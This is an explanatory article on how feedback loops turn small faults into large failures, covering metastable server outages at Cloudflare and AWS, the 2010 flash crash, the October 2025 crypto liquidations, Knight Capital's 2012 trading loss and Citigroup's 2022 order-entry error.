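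*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the problem in a simulation. The simulated server could answer 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. A second program repeated every unanswered request after four steps. The server recovered from a modest surge in demand, but after a larger one its backlog kept growing even when demand had returned to 30. Once requests wait more than four steps, each is sent at least twice, so the server receives at least 60 requests per step and can answer only 35.

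Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the usual emergency measure, turning requests away, treats a symptom. In their simulation, the server wasted work on retries of requests it had already answered. They say handling original requests before retries can prevent the failure without making anyone wait longer. The simulation assumed an endless queue and programs that never stop retrying, so it shows how the failure can happen but not how often it does.

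### How often does this happen in real outages?

Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports. They added one from inside Twitter, where some of them worked, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the previous decade were metastable failures.

Retries sustained more than half of the failures described in public reports. About 45% of the triggers were either hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as a faulty change to settings. Sudden increases in load contributed to about 35% of the incidents. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted just over three days. In more than half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, and some restarted servers to empty their queues.

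The Twitter failure shows that an overload can sustain itself without retries. During a load test on a busy day, queues grew and filled the computers' memory. The software then spent more time clearing unused data, which slowed its other work and made the queues even longer. Engineers cut the load three times, but the success rate stayed below target for many minutes, until they restarted the service.

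The percentages need some caution. Huang and colleagues searched for known signs of metastable failure, including retries and drastic cuts in load, so they were likely to find many of both. They also used their own judgement where reports were vague, and companies mostly publish reports on serious outages. The study is good evidence that self-sustaining overload is a recurring cause of long outages, but it doesn't show how many small overloads turn into long outages.

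Such failures are harder to predict than to explain afterward. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models of queues with simulations and imitation services to estimate when a particular service becomes vulnerable.

### Why recovery can bring a second surge

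Programs that lose a service at the same moment tend to reconnect together. If 60,000 programs each contact a server once a minute at random times, the server receives about 1,000 requests a second. If they all reconnect in the first second after an outage, it receives 60,000 in that second. Engineers call this a thundering herd. Waiting longer before retrying doesn't help if every program waits equally long, so Amazon's guide recommends adding a random delay.

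A service may also be able to handle fewer requests than usual just after a restart. Many services keep copies of popular data in a cache, a fast temporary store, to reduce the load on their database. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000. If the cache is empty after a restart, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

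Servers that crash under load are particularly hard to bring back. Google's guide describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 would almost certainly not help, because the few servers still working would have to handle all of it. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

### Cloudflare, 12 September 2025

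An outage at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, began in its customers' browsers. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a new version of its dashboard, the website where customers manage their settings. The dashboard's code was supposed to call an internal API once when it displayed a page, and again only if certain data changed. But a programmer had included in those data an object that the code recreated whenever the page updated, so the object always looked new and the browser made the same call many times.

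Cloudflare released the faulty dashboard at 16:32 UTC. The Tenant Service, the service behind the API, handled the extra calls until 17:57, when it became overwhelmed while Cloudflare was installing a new version of it. Other Cloudflare APIs used the Tenant Service to check whether requests were authorised, so they began to fail too.

Engineers gave the service more computing resources, and by 18:17 the APIs were 98% available, but the dashboard did not recover. When they restarted the Tenant Service, everyone's dashboard tried to log in again at once, which made the API unstable. The bug made this worse by multiplying those requests. At 18:58 the engineers installed a patch they hoped would help, but it caused a second API outage. They set a temporary rate limit three minutes later and removed the patch at 19:12, which ended the incident after 75 minutes.

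The faulty dashboard code started the outage, and the login surge and the bad patch prolonged it. Too little spare capacity made both worse. The outage was probably not a purely metastable failure, because the original fault was still present. Cloudflare released the dashboard fix only after service had returned, so the additional resources and the rate limit may have let the Tenant Service handle the load.

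Cloudflare's engineers saw the extra traffic immediately but couldn't easily tell retries from new requests. Many retries suggest that a service is failing, while many new requests suggest that something is calling it too often. Cloudflare said that knowing which it was would have made the loop easier to find, and it decided to label retries. Such labels would also let a server handle original requests before retries, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues recommend. Customers' websites stayed up throughout because Cloudflare keeps the systems that carry web traffic separate from those that change settings.

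### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

Five weeks later, two automated processes at AWS collided over one address record and caused a much longer outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the fault lay in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for converting names into numerical addresses. At AWS, a program called the DNS Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses, or plans, and three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put them into effect. Late on 19 October, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, this happened:

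1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor put the latest into effect.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the latest plan with its own outdated one.
4. The other Enactor then deleted old plans as part of a routine clean-up, including the outdated one that was now in use.

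The deletion left DynamoDB's regional name with no addresses. It also left the system in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., so more than four-fifths of it came after engineers had corrected the original fault.

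| Pacific time | Main problem | Why it continued |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m.–2:25 a.m. | Programs could not find DynamoDB | Its address record was empty |
| 2:25–5:28 a.m. | Customers could not start new virtual servers | Attempts to renew server leases timed out and joined the queue again |
| 5:28–10:36 a.m. | Some new virtual servers had no working network connection | Network settings had piled up in a backlog |
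| 5:30–9:36 a.m. | Some applications lost connections | Health checks kept removing working servers |

The second stage closely fits the definition of a metastable failure. AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A management program holds a lease on each machine and must renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the first stage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the program put them back in the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting the program's computers to clear their queues. Every lease was in place just over an hour later.

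The backlog of network settings was a simpler problem, because it would shrink by itself as long as the system processed settings faster than new ones arrived. But it set off another loop, this time in the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. Their automatic health checks tested new virtual servers before the network settings had arrived. The load balancers removed servers that failed and restored them when a later check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which delayed further checks and caused it to take whole groups of servers out of service, including working ones. Engineers ended this by turning off the automatic removal.

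Some of the later errors came from the recovery itself, because engineers had limited how many requests customers could make and did not start relaxing those limits until 11:23 a.m. Services also recovered at different times, and AWS did not finish restoring some customers' Redshift databases until 4:05 a.m. the next day.

### Crawlers and AI agents

Programs can also overload a service without any bug. A crawler downloads large numbers of web pages for purposes such as building a search index or collecting training data for AI models. Human visitors mostly want the same few pages, which a site can serve from its cache, but a crawler may request every page, including ones nobody has opened for years, which the site has to build from its database.

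Suppose a small site has a database that can build three pages a second. Visitors request 20 pages a second, and the cache supplies 90% of them, leaving two a second for the database. If a crawler also requests 1.5 old pages a second that aren't in the cache, the site's traffic rises by only 7.5%, but the database has to build 3.5 pages a second, which is more than it can handle. If the crawler then retries the pages that time out, the overload grows.

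Large services have trouble with unusual traffic too. In another incident in June 2026, GitHub stopped a wave of errors by finding and blocking an abnormal traffic pattern. The traffic could have come from crawlers, a broken script or an attack. GitHub said it would consider changing how it routes requests to parts of the site that both signed-out visitors and automated workflows use. Separate routes could keep a surge of automated requests from slowing the site for people.

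AI agents also add to the ordinary load. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) said its traffic was growing rapidly, in large part because of AI-assisted and agentic software development, and that it was moving to Microsoft's Azure cloud to get more flexible capacity. The report describes a trend but doesn't measure how many requests an agent makes or how often it retries, and it doesn't show that agents caused any of GitHub's nine incidents that month. But even agents that work correctly make an outage more likely if traffic grows faster than capacity, because a smaller disturbance can overload a service that runs closer to its limit.

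## How do trading algorithms turn one order into a crash?

A market can overload even when its computers work perfectly, because it can run short of buyers. An exchange keeps offers to buy and sell in an order book, a list sorted by price. Anyone who sells immediately gets the highest price buyers have offered, then the next highest once those offers run out. A large sale therefore lowers the price, and lowers it more when there are few offers to buy.

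High-frequency traders use programs that trade thousands of times a day. They avoid owning much at any moment, so they soon resell whatever they buy. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price drops to a chosen level. It limits its owner's loss in a slow decline, but in a fast one many such orders can trigger one after another, each pushing the price down towards the level that triggers the next.

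### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

The S&P 500 fell 3% on the morning of 6 May 2010 amid rumours of a Greek default, as Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) recount in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. That afternoon a mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, set out to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is the S&P 500 futures contract that Filimonov and Sornette studied. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

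Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September. *The Flash Crash*, a 2010 draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, adds prices timed to the second.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
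| 2:32 | The program starts selling | 1,127.75 |
| About 2:42 | The decline becomes much steeper | |
| 2:45:27 | Heavy selling continues | 1,062 |
| 2:45:28 | A rush of trades lowers the price again, and the exchange pauses trading | 1,056 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | 1,056.75 |
| 2:45:38 | A rapid climb begins | |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes | |
| 3:06 | The E-mini is almost back to its starting price | 1,123.75 |

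At first, high-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the sales. Some of them bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then began selling what they had bought, often to each other. The 2010 draft calls this a "hot potato" effect, because the same contracts changed hands many times before longer-term investors bought them.

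By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The next trade would have lowered the price by another 6.5 points, so the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it does whenever the next trade would move the price by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them.

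Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from small investors, and some of those were stop-loss orders that the falling prices had triggered. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for one cent. Trades like this happened when the only offers left were stub quotes, placeholder prices that dealers never expected anyone to accept.

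*What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a note by CME Group, which runs the E-mini's exchange, suggests one reason. When a share fell too fast, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it, but orders could move to other exchanges that had not slowed down and might have fewer buyers. Accenture's share price fell to one cent 104 seconds after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it. CME had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges, but the timing supports its account. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price, so a person who had sold at half price was presumably left with the loss.

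### Feedback in the 9% rule

The program's own sales counted as trading volume, and so did every resale of the same contracts. Higher volume then raised the program's target for the next minute. A toy model shows the effect:

S(t+1) = 0.09 × (B + m × S(t))

S(t) is the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, B is the background volume that would have occurred without the program, and m is the total volume that results from each contract the program sells, including the sale itself. If one fast trader buys a contract from the program and sells it to a second, who sells it to an investor, m is 3.

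Each contract the program sells leads it to sell 0.09m more a minute later, so 0.09m acts as a reproduction number. When 0.09m is below 1, the selling rate settles at 0.09 × B × 1/(1 − 0.09m), where 1/(1 − 0.09m) is the multiplier. The table assumes a background volume, B, of 20,000 contracts a minute.

| m | Multiplier | Eventual sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1,978 | 38 minutes |
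| 5 | 1.8 | 3,273 | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 18,000 | 10 minutes |
| 11 | 100 | 180,000 | 9 minutes |

The size of the order was the only firm limit on the program. Just above m = 11, the rate would grow without limit if the program had an endless supply of contracts. With 75,000 to sell, it finishes after about nine minutes, long before the feedback reaches full strength.

CME's volume figures allow a rough check. Traders exchanged 73,880 E-minis in the five minutes from 2:30 and 247,653 in the five minutes from 2:40. If background volume had stayed the same and the program had caused all of the increase, m would have been about 7.8 and the multiplier about 3.4. Other investors were also selling heavily, so the true values were probably lower. The feedback could have made the program sell much faster, but these figures don't suggest that it made the selling grow without limit.

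The rule is weak because it treats volume as a sign that a market can absorb more sales. This usually works, since busy markets tend to have many buyers. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from traders trading the same contracts back and forth, while the number of waiting buyers collapsed.

The same company had sold 75,000 contracts within the previous year without causing a crash. It combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes in May 2010. The market was probably calmer during the earlier sale, so the comparison doesn't prove that the faster selling caused the crash, but it shows that investors could absorb an order of this size.

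### What the high-frequency traders did

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Flash Crash* (2017), the published version of the 2010 draft. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential exchange records that identify the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts.

They first looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position. An account qualified if its end-of-day position was, on average, at most 5% of its trading volume and its holdings stayed close to that end-of-day position from minute to minute. They called the 16 busiest accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They based both groups on trading in the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

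High-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days, but all 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000 contracts without exceeding its normal limits.

Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. As prices fell on 6 May, the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in much the same way as on the days before, and only one of the 21 price effects tested differed significantly. The market makers' pattern did change, but the result for high-frequency traders is evidence against the popular idea that the fastest programs suddenly switched strategy.

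The same trading behaviour can do more damage when fewer buyers are waiting. On normal days, high-frequency traders made about 34% of the sales that took up waiting offers to buy. Their share rose to 55% for the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped, and was 15% just after the drop. They were very good at selling to the last buyers at a price. In a full order book, plenty of buyers are waiting just below, so this selling speeds up a fall of one tick, the smallest price step. In a nearly empty one, the next buyers may be far below, so the same selling can cause a much larger fall.

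Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices fell further. The 2010 draft concluded that they had worsened the crash but not triggered it. The published paper is more cautious, noting that prices and holdings affect each other, so its comparison can't show which caused which. The records also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show who withdrew offers to buy.

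### Could one order have caused the crash?

The regulators' report blamed the selling program together with a nervous market that already had few buyers. The day after the report's release, CME Group objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the program made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest. More than half of the program's sales came while the market was rising.

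The last claim fits the regulators' figures, since the program had about 40,000 contracts left to sell after the pause. The 5% figure needs more explanation, because the program's target was 9%. Part of the gap arises because the program based its target on the previous minute's volume, which was lower. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite a finding that half of the program's orders were limit orders, which can go unfilled if the market drops below their minimum price. The feedback in the 9% rule may therefore have been weaker in the final minutes than in the toy model.

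A seller with a small share of volume can still have a large effect. If traders pass each contract on nine times, the original seller accounts for only a tenth of the volume, even if nobody else wanted to reduce their holdings. Net sales are more informative. According to the 2010 draft, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts, net, during the 13 minutes of decline, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, so without its sales the two sides would have been nearly equal. But the same is true of any other group that sold as much, so the program was only one part of the excess selling.

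Kyle, who worked on both versions of the account study, estimated with Obizhaeva how far an order of this size should move the price. They used a formula based on about 400,000 orders in individual US shares and adjusted it for the much greater volume of trading in the whole market. The formula predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the E-mini lost 5.12% in the five minutes from 2:40. The usual rule of thumb, that selling 1% of a market's value lowers the price by 1%, predicts a fall of only 0.03%.

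Most of the orders the formula is based on took days to complete. Kyle and Obizhaeva think the remaining gap may be due to speed, because the program sold about 15 times faster than comparable earlier orders. In one of their models, the temporary effect on price is proportional to speed, which would raise the predicted fall to about 9%. That is more than the actual fall, so the calculation shows only that speed could have been enough to explain the gap.

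Their model could also explain the rebound. Other traders see very rapid selling and infer that bad news is coming, so they lower the prices they will pay. When no news arrives, prices recover, even if the seller is still selling. This would explain how the program sold more than half its contracts in a rising market, a fact that otherwise seems to support CME's position.

### Broken links between markets

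*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) emphasises a different weakness, the market's reliance on arbitrage. The E-mini trades in one place, but investors can also bet on the S&P 500 through a fund called SPY, whose shares trade on several exchanges. Arbitrageurs keep the two prices aligned. When a large seller pushes the E-mini down, they buy it cheaply and sell SPY, so buyers of SPY indirectly help absorb the sale. If arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on E-mini buyers alone.

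In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017), Menkveld explains the evidence in plainer terms. Prices for the same thing normally stay almost equal across exchanges. On 6 May, they began to differ unusually widely seconds before the steepest drop, for the S&P 500 and the 31 shares that fell the most. A simple statistical alarm could have detected this in many markets at once, but only a program could use a few seconds' warning.

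Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and it doesn't show whether prices drifted apart because arbitrage had failed or because the market was already moving too fast for arbitrageurs to keep up. Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of the excess selling went to a group of traders that probably included arbitrageurs. So arbitrage must have worked for much of the decline, though it could still have failed near the end. The theory is best seen as an addition to the regulators' account, because it explains why a large order had more effect than usual but still depends on that order.

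### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders he plans to cancel before anyone can accept them, to make others believe that many people want to buy or sell. This was deliberate misuse. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted using an automated trading program between 2009 and 2014.

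A judge sentenced Navinder Sarao in January 2020 to a year of home detention, after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them find other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. His guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. He spoofed for years, so his orders alone can't explain why the market collapsed on one particular afternoon.

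Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether spoofing was connected to the crash, using data on the whole visible order book, accurate to the millisecond. Sell orders built up in the hour before the crash in a pattern consistent with spoofing, but they were priced so far above the market that they were unlikely to be filled soon. In data from several days of trading, Aldrich and colleagues found that orders this far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices.

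They concluded that Sarao very probably didn't cause the crash, and that the regulators' explanation of a large, badly executed order in an unsettled market fits the data. They couldn't rule out an indirect effect, because nobody outside the firms knows the rules their programs followed, and some firm's program might have treated Sarao's distant orders as a warning sign and stopped buying. Still, the prosecutors' theory has less support than the regulators' account.

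### Did the five-second pause end the fall?

The E-mini reached its lowest price at the start of the pause and began to recover ten seconds later. CME credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new buy orders.

If the pause worked, it was probably by letting buyers return to the order book while the price wasn't moving. In the 23 minutes after trading resumed, investors who wanted to hold the contract bought over 110,000 more than they sold, about as many as other investors sold. The pause can't have worked by stopping the selling program, which sold more contracts after it than before. Five seconds without trading would barely have reduced the program's target, which depended on a full minute's volume.

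Aldrich and colleagues propose a competing explanation. They found that from about the time the crash began, reports of some SPY trades took longer and longer to reach the public feed, so traders who relied on it may have seen outdated prices mixed with current ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Programs that had stopped buying because the data looked wrong could then have resumed buying.

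The delays could just as well have been a result of very heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work "preliminary and tenuous", and accept that the pause might have been necessary for the feed to correct itself. Prices might also simply have fallen low enough to attract buyers. The data can't separate these explanations, because there was only one crash and several things changed within seconds of each other.

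### The cryptocurrency liquidations of 10 October 2025

Waddell & Reed chose to sell, but software on cryptocurrency exchanges can force a trader to sell. Much of the trading there is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) gives their trading volume on centralised exchanges in 2024 as about $58.5 trillion, compared with $17.4 trillion for the coins themselves.

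A trader needs to put up only part of a contract's value, called margin. If a trader puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 contract that gains when a coin rises, a 10% fall in the coin's price wipes out the margin, as an example in *Autodeleveraging* (2025) shows. If the contract is worth 50 times the margin, a 2% fall is enough. The exchange's software therefore closes the position automatically when the margin gets too low, which is called liquidation.

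Closing a bet on a rising price means selling, which lowers the price and may use up the next trader's margin. If every $1 million of forced sales lowers the price enough to force another $900,000, R is 0.9 and the first $1 million leads to $10 million of forced sales in total. R rises during a crash if buyers withdraw, because each sale then moves the price further. A series of stop-loss orders has a similar effect, but traders have to accept liquidation as a condition of borrowing.

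When the price falls very fast, the exchange may not find a buyer before a position has lost more than its margin. It still owes the winnings to traders who bet the other way. If its reserves can't cover the difference, it may use auto-deleveraging, in which its software closes some of the winning positions as well. This needs no buyers in the order book, so it doesn't directly push the price down.

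The traders who lose out had bet correctly, and some of them need those bets for protection. A fund that owns bitcoin might bet against it to offset the risk. If the exchange closes that bet during a crash, the fund is fully exposed to any further fall. It may then sell its bitcoin, which would put some of the selling pressure back on the market.

On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) cites a figure from the consulting firm FTI that exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the most ever in a day. Bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high, and many smaller coins lost far more.

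The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the amount their owners lost. A trader whose position was ten times their margin would have lost about a tenth of the position's value. The total leaves out trades that people made because they saw prices falling and, if FTI counted only ordinary liquidations, auto-deleveraging.

The exchange Hyperliquid publishes its rules and trade records, so researchers can reconstruct part of what happened there. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that Hyperliquid closed $2.047 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging that day, concentrated in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC. The first wave came to $176.9 million. Prices were falling across the whole exchange, and few traders could have added margin or reviewed their hedges in so short a time.

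This crash began with real news, and the liquidation software worked as the exchanges had designed it to. But the software reacts to a fall in price whatever the cause, so a mistaken order large enough to move the price could start the same chain of forced sales.

No one knows how much of the fall came from forced sales. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compares seven crashes in bitcoin futures on Binance, a large exchange, from May 2022 to October 2025. Binance no longer provides its record of individual liquidations, so the study had to infer them from the number of open contracts and the flow of urgent orders. Daily totals exist, but they are too coarse to trace a chain of liquidations, which can finish in minutes. The study also found that early-warning signals varied from crash to crash, which makes it hard to prevent the next one by watching a single measure.

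## How did one outdated server cost Knight Capital $460 million?

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a New Jersey firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, kept trading after it had filled its customers' orders because it could no longer count what it had bought and sold. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash had stopped once it sold its 75,000 contracts. The fullest account of the Knight incident is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

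### How the old code came back

Knight's order router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. A router has to count the shares it has already bought so that it stops sending child orders once it has bought all 1,000.

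The fault built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence. Power Peg could no longer tell when it had filled an order, and nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that handled small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.
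4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

The flag now started the new code on seven servers, where the code worked correctly, but it started Power Peg on the eighth. After trading opened at 9:30, the eighth server sent child orders in rapid sequence for each parent order it received, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled but didn't pass this information to the router.

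### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The averages, based on the SEC's totals, are:

| | Total | Per customer order | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 18,900 | 1,500 |
| Shares | 397 million | 1.9 million | 147,000 |
| Loss | $460 million | $2.2 million | $170,000 |

Each trade was for only about 100 shares, so a size limit on single orders would have let nearly all of them through.

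By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Its own trading had moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. Goldman Sachs then agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount, according to *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced. The loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions and exceeded Knight's revenue for the previous quarter. Six investors rescued the firm with $400 million on 6 August, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

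### The missed chances to stop it

Some early orders triggered the first warnings at about 8:01 a.m. By the time the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems had sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

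Once trading began, comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it would have exposed the error. An automated check could have done this without any information about Power Peg, since child orders should never add up to more than their parent order. Knight had checks for mistaken orders, but most came before the router, where the orders were still correct. The router had a price cap, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

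The surplus shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop orders, and the account's final position was more than 3,000 times the limit. The position grew by an average of more than $2 million a second. Trading started more slowly, but even at a hundredth of that rate, a working limit would have stopped the orders within a minute and a half.

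Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. Their monitoring program, PMON, showed positions but not their limits, so the person watching had to remember each limit. It sent no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the growing position had come from.

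Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad software update, but here the previous version contained the fault, so incoming orders with the reused flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

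The SEC order doesn't give a time for the fault's spread from one server to eight. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that trading in all New York Stock Exchange shares was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third, and peaked at six times the average at 9:58. The fault's spread could explain some of that growth.

Knight also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

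### What the exchange contributed

The New York Stock Exchange's new programme gave Knight a reason to change its router in a hurry. Regulators had approved the programme only a month before its launch (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*). But at least two competitors chose not to write new software for the first day (*Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles*, New York Times, 2012). Knight's seven updated servers also handled the programme's orders correctly, so the programme doesn't seem to have been at fault.

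The exchange's automatic matching let the error grow quickly because each child order was valid by itself. Exchange staff soon noticed the unusual trading and phoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). They called several more times before deciding to cut the firm off. The New York Times article puts the cut-off about 45 minutes into the incident, although the SEC's order describes Knight as having stopped the orders. Disconnecting Knight during the first call would have prevented roughly 40 of the 45 minutes of trading.

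The exchange had limited authority to act because most of its rules concerned sharp changes in price, whereas the first sign of trouble was volume. The SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains that trading in an individual stock paused after its price moved 10% within five minutes, but only from 9:45, so the circuit breakers didn't apply for the first third of the incident. Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* (2012) lists five stocks in which trading paused. The pauses stopped everyone from trading those five, but the faulty program could still trade the other 149.

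The exchange also undid little of the damage. It cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only at prices at least 30% from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). SEC chair Mary Schapiro argued that circuit breakers and clear rules on cancelling trades had helped limit the impact, in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012). These measures may have limited the impact on other investors, but they left Knight with nearly all of its mistaken trades.

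Knight was still mostly responsible. It could have prevented the accident by checking one server and contained the damage by limiting its own orders, whatever the exchange did. The SEC fined it $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The exchange's weakness was relying on phone calls to stop a program making 1,500 trades a second. Within weeks, according to Markets Media, the main US exchanges said they were ready to watch for unusually high volumes from their members and to introduce kill switches.

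### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, a human error at Citigroup was subject to many more automatic controls. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the risk from a client's order. One of the tools for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system directly. It had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

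The screen then appeared to confirm the right amount. The trader checked a field that normally shows an order's value, but the price feed behind it was down, and the system had filled in a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, a number the trader expected for a sale. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes what happened to the 349 stock orders in the basket:

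| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

(The values are rounded and don't add up exactly to $444 billion.)

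A trader can't override a hard limit. The main one here applied to each stock separately and was set at $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader meant to create, so it blocked only the largest orders. Citigroup's New York desk also had a hard limit on the total value of a basket, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion in 2022. Either the same limit in London or one that compared each order with the stock's usual daily trading would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup used the second kind for orders sent straight to exchanges, but not for orders like these, which went through a trading algorithm first.

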